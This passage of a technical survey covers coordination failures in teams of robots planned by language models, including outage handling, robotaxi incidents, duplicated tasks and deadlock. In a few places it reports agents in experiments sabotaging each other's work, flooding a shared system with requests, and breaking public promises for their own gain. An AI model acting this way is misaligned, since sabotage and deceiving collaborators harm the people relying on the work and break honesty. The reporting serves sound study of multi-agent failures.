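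Databases often let two operations run and undo one if they conflict. Robots cannot always do that, because R1 may be halfway down the aisle with a box when the program detects the conflict.

*Communication-Efficient Digital-Twin Coordination for Heterogeneous LLM Embodied Agents over Computing Power Networks* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes the language model from the central server. In a simulated team of robot arms, each arm's own model chooses an action, reports it and starts at once. The server applies fixed rules to the reports and, if actions conflict, tells some arms to stop. The system succeeded about as often as conventional methods, and on a sorting task it needed less than a seventieth as much communication. But an arm that receives no message carries on, so if a stop order is lost, two arms may continue towards the same spot.

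### What robots can do when the planner is silent

A robot cannot tell directly whether its planner is slow or gone. With 12 robots and the random delays above, a robot that gives up after 10 seconds would wrongly conclude on 37% of its requests that it had lost the planner. A limit of 30 seconds reduces this to 5%, but leaves the robot without guidance for longer when the planner has stopped.

The server can send a short signal every second to show that the connection works. That signal may continue after the model has hung, so robots also need a time limit for the model's answers.

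Once a robot has concluded that it is on its own, it has four main options:

| Response | When it works | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is out of the way and has no urgent task | It blocks an aisle, an exit or a traffic lane, or its battery is low |
| Finish the last order | The order is short and affects no other robot | The plan has changed, or the lost message was an order to stop |
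| Follow a local rule | Engineers foresaw the situation | Robots apply the rule to different information, or the task needs a joint decision |
| Choose a new leader | The outage is long and the team has urgent work | The old planner is still directing some of the robots |

Suppose the whole team loses contact while R1 is in the aisle. If every robot stops, R1 blocks the only route to the charger. If every robot finishes its last order, R1 leaves the aisle, but R2 may already have an order to enter it from the other end.

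A local rule works better here. Under this rule, a robot in the aisle continues to the end it is facing, and a robot outside stays out. This clears the aisle without any messages. But R2 is still at the dock with a nearly empty battery, and nobody has told R3 and R4 to move the pallet away from the fire exit.

A robot that waits for its planner can run out of power, which adds a second failure to the first. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes driverless cars that ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco. Those cars had not lost contact, but R2 would face the same problem if it just waited for the planner to return.

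### How a divided team ends up with two leaders

A new leader could send R2 to the charger and R3 and R4 to the pallet, but this is risky because the old leader may still be working.

Suppose the server is in the storage area and the radio link to the dock fails. R1, R5 and R6 are in storage and still receive orders. R2, R3 and R4 are at the dock, where they can reach one another but not the server. They conclude that the planner has stopped and choose R3 as their leader.

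R3's planner sends R2 into the aisle to recharge. The central planner's latest information shows R2 waiting at the dock, so it sends R1 in from the other end. Each decision is reasonable given the information available to that planner. The safety filter prevents a collision, but the two robots now face each other in the aisle. When the link returns, the dock robots may receive orders from both planners, whose records of each robot's current task differ.

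Protocols for replacing a leader usually require support from more than half the members. That would prevent two leaders here, but with three robots on each side, neither side would have a majority and the team would have no leader. A simpler precaution is for the central planner to keep its own robots out of any area that a silent robot could have reached, which would have kept R1 out of the aisle.

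### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis normally treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), they sometimes also ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many requests came in at once that a backlog formed, and the late answers added to the congestion.

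A Waymo director told city supervisors in March 2026 that some cars stood at intersections while they waited for an answer, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) says they lasted two minutes or more and involved more than 1,500 cars. But Waymo told The Voice of San Francisco that just over 800 of its cars had entered the affected area, so some must have stopped more than once, and KQED seems to have confused stoppages with cars.

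The county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reports that the stopped Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo's emergency phone line was also overloaded, and one city dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold.

Waymo itself said that requests for confirmation caused the backlog. It largely repeated this explanation to the state regulator in January, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). The explanation fits the events, but Waymo has not published how many requests the cars sent or how long they waited. Lost contact may also have contributed, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut knocked out mobile phone networks. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles,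 told Fortune (2025) that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

The power cut made many cars send requests at the same time, and a rough calculation suggests that this timing mattered more than the total number of requests. Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty for its 3,000 cars in February 2026 (Waymo, 2026). If the 7,000 crossings had been spread evenly over 11 hours, there would have been about 11 a minute. Even if each had needed one check, 70 people would have had more than six minutes for each. The assistants also had other cities to serve, and there may have been fewer of them in December, but they could probably have managed a steady flow.

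Waymo's fleet differs from a robot team with a central language-model planner in two ways. First, the cars drive themselves and ask for advice only when they are unsure. Centrally planned robots need an answer for every new task, so a backlog would stop more of their work. Second, 70 people can usually advise 70 cars separately because advice to one car rarely affects another, whereas parallel planners in a warehouse have to give compatible answers.

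Waymo responded by giving its cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It also said it had improved its staffing for major incidents. The first change lowers r in the load formula, and the second adds capacity.

### The Wuhan outage

A similar failure followed on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 driverless taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. They belonged to Apollo Go, a service run by the technology company Baidu. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that police blamed a "system failure". Semafor's *Major outage hits Chinese robotaxis firm* (2026) describes cars stopped in the fast lanes of busy highways and at least three accidents. Police said no one was injured.

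The cause is still uncertain. Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) reports that Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought communication between the cars and the company's servers was more likely to have broken down than the driving software. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) states as fact that lost contact triggered a rule that made the cars stop in place, but gives no source. The service returned to parts of Wuhan in August, and FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported in September that the company had still not published the cause.

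If iFeng is right, the cars followed their rule, but the rule was dangerous in a traffic lane. Zhu said the cars should ideally have pulled over. Several American companies told Markey's office that their cars often do this when they cannot reach a remote assistant in time.

China suspended new robotaxi licences in April and began issuing them again after an industry-wide safety review, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). A mandatory national standard is due to take effect in July 2027. It sets out when and how a self-driving car must switch to a minimal-risk response, according to Legal Daily's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026). A June draft, which iFeng describes, required cars to handle an unstable connection or a failure of remote assistance using only their onboard systems.

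## Duplicated, conflicting and missed actions among robots that plan by dialogue

Robots that plan for themselves don't have to wait for a central planner, but they must agree on who does what. When their planners are language models, they usually reach agreement by sending one another messages in ordinary language.

Suppose the six warehouse robots have no central planner. In each round, every robot's planner writes one message to the other five, reads the messages it receives and then chooses an action. A single round can go wrong in four ways:

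- Two robots take the same task. R5 and R6 both announce that they will fetch a box from the same shelf, because each planner wrote its message before it had read the other's.
- Nobody takes a task. Moving the pallet needs two of the three robots at the dock. R3's planner assumes that R2 and R4 will do it, R4's planner assumes that R2 and R3 will, and both robots take other jobs.
- The robots agree on something false. R2 reports that the aisle is clear, although its camera covers only the near end. R5 and R6 repeat the report, so it looks as if three robots had checked.
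- A robot acts against its own message. R1 announces that it will wait outside the aisle, and then its planner sends it in.

The first failure wastes a trip, the second leaves the fire exit blocked, and either of the last two can cause R1 and R2 to meet head-on in the aisle.

### Choosing without knowing what the others see

Suppose R2 cannot see whether R1 is in the aisle. R2 has to wait if R1 is there, and should go and recharge if not. If both cases are equally likely and look the same from the dock, R2 will be right at most half the time, however good its model is. *GenCoord* (Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument to show when two agents need to communicate. A message from R1 would solve the problem, but R1's planner first has to infer that R2 needs it.

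The number of possible policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. Suppose a robot has five possible actions and observes at each step whether the aisle looks clear. Over three steps, it can have any of 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 observation histories. A policy must give an action for each history, so one robot has 5¹⁴, or about 6 billion, possible policies. A fourth step raises that to about 10²¹. The best policy for one robot also depends on which policy each of the others follows.

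Bernstein and colleagues proved, in a paper published in full in 2002, that no method can solve every case efficiently. Unlike many hardness results in computer science, their proof does not rest on an unproved assumption.

The result is a limited guide to practice, partly because it concerns only exact solutions. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* presents a method that comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance in finite time, though it may still take a long time.

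*Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that planning for a team whose members together observe the full state becomes easier, though still NP-complete, if no robot's actions affect another robot's surroundings or observations. An efficient algorithm exists if the robots also share a single goal and all actions have equal costs. Giving each robot its own zone therefore makes planning easier, unless robots share an aisle or two must lift something together, because their actions then affect each other.

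Third, the theorem does not predict how often language models will fail. Measuring the failure rate takes experiments, and many of the available ones use software agents, which are language models that edit files or search databases. Li and colleagues warn that results from these agents transfer poorly to robots. Tests of software agents usually assume that actions succeed, observations are accurate, messages arrive and all agents have the same abilities. Errors in reasoning and communication can occur in both settings, but a success rate measured with software agents is a poor guide to how a robot team will perform.

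### Duplicated and missed tasks

*Can LLM Agents Coordinate Without Negotiation?* (Sinishaw, Meriaux and Dudek, 2026) studied duplicate claims using two to six simulated robots that each had to reach a different goal on a grid. Each robot's model ranked the goals, and the robots exchanged their rankings once. If several robots wanted the same goal, each one's model chose which robot should get it, without seeing the others' answers.

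Seven small open models produced 8,511 conflicts in 3,500 runs. All the robots involved in a conflict named the same winner at the first attempt in 60.6% of cases with Llama 3.1 8B, the lowest rate, and 99.0% with Gemma 4 12B, the highest. The rate exceeded 90% for five of the seven models.

A fixed rule, such as giving the goal to the robot with the lowest number, always produces agreement but ignores distances. In one example, R1 is three steps from goal G and five from goal H, while R2 is four steps from G and eight from H. The rule sends R1 to G and R2 to H, so the team finishes after eight steps. Swapping the goals would reduce this to five. Compared with the rule, the models' choices shortened the average finishing time by 0.3 to 2.8 steps, depending on the model, and cut failed runs from 37 to 9.

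The simulation helped the robots, though, by picking a winner at random if they disagreed twice. This happened in 16.3% of conflicts with Llama 3.1 8B. The robots also all had the same complete map. The experiment shows that good models can settle a duplicate claim once they have the facts, but it does not show that robots with different information will notice one.

Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, which helps when they have to name one winner but not when they should split up. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 30 software agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them each created a separate line of work under exactly the same name. R5 and R6 run the same model and have nearly the same view, so they could easily pick the same box.

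In later versions of that experiment, groups of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, often made conflicting changes and then abandoned them. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview combined most of their changes, but mainly because they kept to separate files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and combined most of their work. Robots would also conflict less if they worked separately, but they could not then move a pallet that requires two robots.

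Agents can also conflict because people give them incompatible jobs. Anthropic told three software agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. With every model tested, the agents began to sabotage one another's work. With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Robots would face a similar conflict if two supervisors wanted the same pallet in different places.

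Missed tasks have a similar cause to duplicated ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) explains that agents with a poor understanding of their teammates can both repeat work and leave tasks undone, even if each acts sensibly on what it knows. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, found such failures among software agents. Some agents reported documents as missing when another agent had them but nobody had asked for them. Lead agents often submitted their work before the others had replied, especially in larger teams.

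Seeing what a partner is doing may help a robot more than guessing what it will do next. Szlatincsán, Ziliotto and colleagues (2026), in *Observe, Share, or Predict?*, ran 1,000 household tasks with a robot and a simulated human, each controlled by its own language model and unable to talk to the other. Letting each see the other's current action when they were in the same room reduced wasted effort with all four models tested. Sharing the positions of objects cut the time needed by up to 25% but barely changed the success rate.

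Asking each model to predict its partner's next action lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 combinations of model and available information. This suggests that R5 should report where it is going, so that R6's planner does not have to predict it. But the simulator supplied perfect information about the partner, and a real robot would have to recognise its partner's actions through a camera.

### False agreement

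A group can agree on the wrong answer even when its members together have all the facts. Anthropic had groups of four software agents discuss and vote on a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts each known to only one agent showed that the other was better.

Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups running the other models chose correctly between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups failed because their members did not share or use what they knew.

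The same thing could happen in the warehouse. If R1 is in the aisle and the other five robots agree that the aisle is clear, the team needs R1 to object and the others to change their plans. A central planner would make that discussion unnecessary, but only if the planner received R1's report.

Agents also tend to accept one another's statements. In more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent going back to a source unprompted to check another agent's factual claim. In some runs, one agent wrongly reported that it had no access to something, and the others believed it and stopped trying. These agents worked for different people or organisations and could not see one another's files.

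A robot can sometimes check a claim with its own sensors, but only if its planner calls for the check. The planner also needs the claim's source, because when R5 and R6 repeat R2's report about the aisle, the team still has only one observation. If every message includes which robot made the observation and when, the other planners can at least identify repeated reports.

### Messages that do not match actions

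*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a widely used list of 14 types of failure in teams of software agents, and applied it to 1,642 recorded runs. Needlessly repeated steps made up 15.7% of the failures, actions that did not match the agent's own reasoning 13.2%, and wrong assumptions that the agent could have cleared up by asking 6.8%.

The models dated from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages are probably out of date. The 13.2% figure also comes from comparing an agent's actions with its reasoning, which is not always what it tells its teammates. The mechanism can still affect robots, because a planner that concludes it should "wait" and then outputs "enter" has probably already told its teammates that it will wait.

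A mismatch can also arise without any error in reasoning. In *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), up to five agents did household tasks in a simulation. Each agent wrote a message, read the others' messages, and then chose its action. Under the same procedure in the warehouse, R1's planner could announce that R1 will wait, read R2's report that the aisle is clear, and sensibly send R1 in instead. But R2's planner has read only the announcement, so it may send R2 in too. To prevent this, a robot would have to either keep to its announcement for the rest of the round or send a correction and wait for a reply.

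Some mismatches between what a model announces and what it does are deliberate. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) tested language models in games where they publicly announced a move and then privately chose one, and found that the models readily broke their promises for their own gain. Robots that share a single goal have much less to gain from breaking promises.

Agents can keep an agreement and still fail because the agreement itself was wrong. In one experiment, Zhu and colleagues had two agents in Minecraft agree on who would make an item and what they would hand over. The researchers replaced one agent's correct reply with a reply that gave the job to the wrong agent. In 480 trials, the agents reached 403 agreements and kept all of them. They delivered the right item each time, but none of the trials succeeded, because the wrong agent had made it. Similarly, if R3 and R4 agree to move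 the wrong pallet, checking only whether they kept their agreement will not reveal the mistake.

### How messages multiply

If each of N robots sends a message to every other robot, one round takes N(N − 1) messages. The number of messages grows roughly with the square of the team's size. If the planners write one after another and each takes two seconds, a round also gets longer:

| Robots | Messages per round | Time for one round, taking turns |
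|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 seconds |
| 6 | 30 | 12 seconds |
| 12 | 132 | 24 seconds |
| 32 | 992 | 64 seconds |

Over a shared radio channel, 32 robots need only 32 broadcasts, but each planner must still read 31 messages. If all the planners write at once, a round takes about two seconds whatever the size of the team. But then R5 and R6 both claim the box before either planner has read the other's message, so they need a second round to resolve the conflict.

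The prompts also grow if planners keep earlier messages. Li and colleagues report that this history filled the models' context windows in the DMAS tests by Chen and colleagues. Newer models can fit it, but a long history has the same drawback as a long central prompt.

Robots can send fewer messages by talking only to their neighbours. With four neighbours each, 32 robots send 128 messages per round instead of 992. But R1 and R2, the two robots that most need to talk, may be at opposite ends of the aisle and not count as neighbours.

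Agents that compete for a shared channel can overload it. In one of Anthropic's software experiments, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

### Robots that gathered at one point

*Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2024) describes the flocking test mentioned earlier, in which a formation of five agents collapsed towards its centre. Each agent had its own copy of GPT-3.5-Turbo, which received all the agents' positions in every round and chose where its own agent should go. In nearly 60% of the ten circle tests, the agents gathered at one point instead of spreading out.

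Every model had all the agents' positions, so a lack of data on current positions was not the cause. But the prompt named only the shape, not where each agent should stand, and the models tended to move their agents towards the group's average position.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *LLM-Flock*, tried to solve this by making the robots settle on one plan before they move:

1. Each robot's model writes target positions for the whole team and picks one for itself.
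2. The robot sends this plan to the robots within radio range, along with a score: the number of robots in range divided by the size of the team.
3. If a neighbour has a higher score and a different plan, the robot adopts that plan and takes the nearest free position in it.
4. The model proposes the robot's next move, and a program checks it against the neighbours' moves. If two robots would come too close, the one nearer its target has to choose again. After three failed attempts, it stays where it is.

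Without step 3, even GPT-5 failed to produce stable formations with three, eight or ten robots. Each model can write a valid triangle, but the triangles may point in different directions, and two robots may choose the same corner. With step 3, GPT-5 formed the shapes consistently in simulation. Some other models took longer and left larger errors.

Li and Zhou also tested for collisions with ten simulated robots and three models. When the instructions for avoiding collisions were only in the prompt, robots collided in 4 of 10 trials with GPT-5, 4 with Claude 4.5 and 6 with DeepSeek-R1. There were no collisions when the checking program was used.

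The method also formed shapes with up to five small drones, but the demonstration left out the model's real response time, which can exceed 10 seconds per move. The score measures how well connected a robot is, not how good its plan is, so a bad plan from a well-connected robot can spread through the team. If all six warehouse robots are within range of each other, they all score 5/6, so under the published rule none would adopt another's plan. A tie-break, such as the lowest robot number, would fix this.

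Agents also have trouble with large maps. *When LLM Agent Teams Fail at Topological Spatial Reasoning Under Partial Observability* (Gama, Diguet and Ranasinghe, 2026) tested three text-only agents that had to find and defuse five bombs in a building. Each agent received the full map as text and shared a chat log with the others, but could inspect only the bombs in its own room. The team had 100 rounds and could score at most 90.

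With OpenAI's o4-mini, teams scored 90 on maps of up to 16 rooms, 83 with 53 rooms and 20 with 100 rooms. On the largest map, 90% of their actions were still valid, so the low score came mostly from poor plans rather than impossible commands. The results do not show that decentralised control caused the drop, because larger buildings also take longer to cross and the study did not test a central planner on the same maps.

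### The case for dialogue

Robots that plan by dialogue can use the information each one has about its own body and surroundings. For example, R2 has an exact reading of its battery level, and R3 may find that the pallet is stuck. A central planner can use such facts only if the robots report them.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found in tests in simulated homes that communication can be worth the overhead. Removing it consistently lowered performance, most of all in larger teams and in tasks where each agent could enter only some of the rooms and had to pass objects on.

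Agents that asked a partner to do something specific, such as pick up a particular object, had success rates 12 to 13 percentage points higher than agents that did not. Dividing the work broadly, such as by giving each agent a room, made little difference when agents could go anywhere and was associated with lower success when they had to pass objects on. These are correlations, and agents may send different messages when a task is going badly.

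Stronger models remove some failures. Most models in these tests did best in pairs with a leader, but GPT-5.4 did about as well when the agents simply broadcast messages. The best models that Sinishaw and colleagues tested almost always settled duplicate claims, and Mythos 5 did far better than the other models in Anthropic's tests of group decisions. However, Cemri and colleagues doubted that better models alone would be enough, and groups of Mythos 5 agents still chose wrongly about 15% of the time.

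Fixed message formats may also help. In the system of Zhu and colleagues, an agent sends a short list of the steps it will take and the steps its partner should take next. A program checks that the two agents' plans fit together before either acts. Agents using the same DeepSeek model succeeded in all 768 trials with this format and in 766 with free dialogue. Free dialogue used eight times as much message traffic, and agents took an average of 6.2 seconds to agree, compared with 4.3 seconds with the fixed format.

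In this test, the format mainly saved time, since free dialogue already worked almost every time. A separate comparison with a small trained model suggests that brevity matters more than structure. The agents took a median of 2.3 seconds to agree using the short format, but 7.1 seconds using a wordier format with the same fields, which was as long as they took with free dialogue. All the tests used two agents, reliable messages and a world that did not change by itself.

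Voting is another way to limit what planners have to discuss. In *Many Minds, One Path*, by Yu, Liu and colleagues, each agent's language model proposes a strategy from a fixed list, such as "maintain" or "adjust", and the majority decides. Learned controllers then carry out the chosen strategy. In simulations of walking robots with a shared load, traffic lights and a power grid, this improved stability by up to 44% over the best existing methods. A vote gives the whole team one strategy, but it can be the wrong one if, for example, five robots that cannot see into an aisle outvote the one that is in it.

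## Deadlock and livelock

Robots can agree on who does what and still block one another on the way to their tasks. In a deadlock, each robot waits for another and none can proceed. In a livelock, the robots keep moving or talking but make no progress. R1 and R2 are deadlocked if they stop face to face in the aisle. They are in a livelock if they keep backing out, finding the aisle clear and driving in again at the same time.

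### Four conditions for a deadlock

Deadlock is an old problem in computing, where programs compete for memory, files and printers. It can happen only if four conditions hold at the same time. The table applies them to two situations in the warehouse. In the aisle, R1 has entered from the storage end and R2 from the dock. At the charger, R5 has finished charging but stays there until it can use the aisle, while R2 waits in the aisle for the charger.

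| Condition | In the aisle | At the charger |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive use | Two robots cannot occupy the same stretch of aisle | Only one robot can charge at a time, and R5 cannot pass R2 |
| Holding while waiting | Each robot keeps its stretch while it waits for the other's | R5 keeps the charger while it waits for the aisle, and R2 keeps the aisle while it waits for the charger |
| No forced release | Nothing makes either robot back out | Nothing makes R5 leave the charger or R2 leave the aisle |
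| Circular waiting | R1 waits for R2, and R2 waits for R1 | R5 waits for R2, and R2 waits for R5 |

Removing any one condition prevents the deadlock, but each remedy has a cost:

- Engineers can end exclusive use by building a passing bay or a second charger, which takes money and floor space.
- They can forbid holding while waiting by making a robot reserve everything it needs at once. R1 then gets the whole aisle or none of it. A robot going the same way as R1 also has to wait, and R2 may wait a long time for the aisle and the charger to be free together.
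- They can allow forced release by letting a program order R1 to back out. R1 loses time, and it cannot reverse if another robot has followed it in.
- They can rule out circular waiting by making all robots take resources in one fixed order, such as the charger before the aisle. R2 then stays out of the aisle until it has the charger, so R5 can leave. The charger stands idle while R2 drives to it.

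A planner may break such a rule even when it is in the prompt, but a reservation program can enforce it if robots cannot enter the aisle without the program's permission.

### When both robots give way

Suppose R1 and R2 arrive at opposite ends of the aisle at the same moment. In each round, each robot yields with probability *q*, independently of the other. The round settles the matter only if exactly one of them yields, which has this probability:

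P = q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q)

On average, the robots need 1/P rounds.

| q | Exactly one yields | Both yield | Neither yields | Average rounds | Still unresolved after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 5.6 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 5.6 | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No end | 100% |

Robots that almost always yield do as badly as robots that almost never yield, because they keep waiting outside the aisle instead of meeting in it. If a round takes one two-second model call, robots with *q* = 0.9 need about 11 seconds on average to settle who goes first, compared with four seconds at *q* = 0.5.

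Identical robots that always make the same choice in the same situation never break the tie, and copies of one language model can come close to behaving this way. In practice, R1 and R2 differ in ID number, load and battery level. A rule such as "the robot with the lower battery goes first" breaks the tie in one round, as long as the two battery levels are different and both robots have the same readings for them.

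### Five agents and five forks

The probability that a language model yields varies, so its behaviour has to be measured. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) does this with the dining philosophers puzzle. Five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs the forks on both sides to eat. At each step, an agent can take the left fork, take the right fork, put down what it holds or wait. If all five take their left fork at once, each holds one fork and waits for a neighbour's.

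The agents either acted all at once or took turns. These are the shares of runs that ended in deadlock, without any messages between agents:

| Model | Runs of each kind | All at once | Taking turns | Meals per step, all at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% | 0.27 |
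| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random choice | 30 | 13.3% | 0% | 0.30 |

No model deadlocked less often than random choice, but the samples are too small for a firm ranking. GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 5 of 20 runs (95% confidence interval 11–47%) and random choice in 4 of 30 (5–30%), and these intervals overlap widely. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Grok 4.1 produced more meals than random choice, so they coordinated better than their deadlock rates suggest.

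Hasan and BusiReddyGari use "deadlock" broadly. They count a run as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent has two, even though the agents could still put their forks down. They also count some runs that reach the limit of 30 steps. They write that they do this whenever an agent has not yet eaten its target number of meals, but their results do not fit that rule. GPT-5.2 averaged 0.115 meals per step when taking turns, or at most 3.5 meals in 30 steps. That is too few for all five agents to eat even once, yet its deadlock rate was 0%.

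The timeouts explain the surprising failures under turn-taking, where each agent knows the previous agent's move before it acts. In its deadlocked runs, Claude Opus 4.5 waited in about 36% of its actions, compared with 11% for Gemini 2.5 Flash in runs without deadlock. The Claude agents alternated between waiting and useless attempts to take a fork. None ever held two forks or put one down.

### What ended the deadlocks

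Hasan and BusiReddyGari then changed one thing at a time for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that had deadlocked most often:

| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.15 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 90% | 0.27 |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages | 5% | 0.53 |
| Prompt to predict what the neighbours will do | 5% | 0.59 |
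| Prompt to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% | 0.28 |
| Prompt with an ordering rule | 0% | 0.73 |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% | 1.11 |

One round of messages probably fails because all the agents write at the same time, so none can reply before acting. With three rounds, some agents can change their plans before they act. This takes four to five times as many model calls per run, and the agents still did what they had announced only 76% of the time.

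The ordering rule required even-numbered agents to take the right fork first and odd-numbered agents to take the left. Of the changes tried at the five-agent table, it produced the most meals and needed no extra calls, but it distributed the meals least evenly. In a warehouse, a rule that keeps traffic moving could likewise leave R2 waiting at the dock until its battery runs out.

Most of these tests had only 20 runs, so even when none ended in deadlock, the true rate could be as high as 16%. Predicting the neighbours also may not help in other tasks, because the same kind of instruction lowered success in Szlatincsán and colleagues' household tests.

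Deadlock also fell for Llama 4 Maverick, from 76.7% with five agents to 16.7% with ten. Agents at a round table deadlock only if every one of them holds a fork and waits for another, so a single agent can prevent it by putting its fork down or delaying picking one up. Ten agents are less likely than five to all make the same move. A warehouse has no similar protection, because two robots are enough to block an aisle and each additional robot creates more chances for two to meet.

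Some models did better in a newer test. In *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), five agents acted one at a time, in a new random order each round, for only five rounds. Each model was tested in 30 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 each deadlocked in 10% of their runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules differ too much from DPBench's for these results to show how far the models have improved.

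Mistral Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, deadlocked in 17% of these runs, but its agents never ate a meal. They deliberately waited in 6% of their actions, so they were mostly active without making progress, which looks like livelock. Their score was still 0.83, close to the 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.7, because the scoring formula included a full point for avoiding deadlock. Tests of robot teams therefore need a separate measure of finished work.

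### How a safety filter causes a standstill

Robots can also reach a deadlock without any bad decision by a planner, because the collision-avoidance filter described earlier stops them at the minimum distance D. Grover, Liu and Sycara (2022), in *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock*, proved that this can stop them for good. In their example, two robots face each other on a straight line, and each one's goal lies behind the other robot:

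1. Each robot's controller asks for a velocity straight towards the goal, which is also straight towards the other robot.
2. The filter picks the nearest velocity that satisfies the barrier condition. The condition limits only how fast the robots approach each other, so the filter reduces the speed and leaves the direction unchanged. Neither robot starts to turn.
3. At distance *d*, each robot may approach at no more than α(d² − D²)/(4d), half of the limit for the pair. With D = 1 metre and α = 1 per second, this is 0.21 metres a second at 1.5 metres apart and 0.05 at 1.1 metres.
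4. The robots creep towards the minimum distance and come to rest there. Their controllers still ask for forward motion, and the filter still returns zero.

The result holds no matter how strongly each controller pushes its robot towards its goal, so giving R1 a more aggressive controller than R2 does not help. In an experiment with three real robots, all three stopped short of their goals and a person had to intervene.

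In open space, two robots rarely line up this exactly. A small random push may free them, but Grover and colleagues point out that they may get stuck again. *Deadlock Analysis and Resolution in Multi-Robot Systems (Extended Version)* (2019) adds that a random push can break the safety rule. It instead has the robots rotate around each other at a constant distance and then continue to their goals. R1 and R2 could do this on the open floor, but the aisle is too narrow, so one has to back out.

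### Slowing down early

Preventing two robots from meeting is better than resolving a deadlock afterwards. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) describes a test that each robot can run for itself. The robot measures the angle between its position relative to the other robot and their relative velocity. If the angle shows that they are heading for the same point, one robot speeds up or slows down just enough for them to pass it at different times.

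If both robots have length *l* and are at distance *d* from the point where their paths cross, the faster one must travel *d* + *l* to clear that point before the slower one has travelled *d*. It must therefore be at least 1 + *l*/*d* times as fast. For robots one metre long, the minimum speed ratio is 1.33 at a distance of three metres and 2 at one metre. *LIVEPOINT* (2025), a later decentralised version, requires a ratio of at least 2.

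This works well at a doorway or crossing, but less well in a long aisle. If the aisle is ten metres long and the robots are each three metres from opposite ends, R1 has to travel 14 metres before R2 has travelled three. R2 would have to approach at about a fifth of R1's speed, which is hardly different from waiting.

### A foundation model as a rescuer

Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Foundation Models to the Rescue*, use a foundation model only after robots get stuck. Their robots have to reach separate goals among obstacles without losing radio contact with the team, so one stuck robot can hold up all the others. The method has four steps:

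1. The team measures its average speed and average distance to the goals. If the speed is below a threshold while the goals are still far away, it declares a deadlock.
2. A language model receives the positions of the robots, their goals and all the obstacles seen so far as text. A vision-language model receives a map instead. The model returns the number of one robot, the leader, and a list of waypoints for it.
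3. The other robots line up behind the leader, each following the nearest robot that already has a place in the line.
4. After 100 time steps, about 30 seconds, the robots head for their own goals again.

A learned controller keeps the robots apart and within radio range throughout, so a bad waypoint can waste time but should not cause a collision.

The tests covered 20 simulated rooms with five robots, 20 mazes with 25 robots and 11 mazes with 50. The controller alone never succeeded, partly because the rooms were designed to trap it. With most of the foundation models, a larger share of robots reached their goals than with a conventional path-search program. When leaders and waypoints were chosen at random, fewer than half of the robots reached their goals. In a demonstration, four real robots got stuck without GPT-3.5 but finished with its help.

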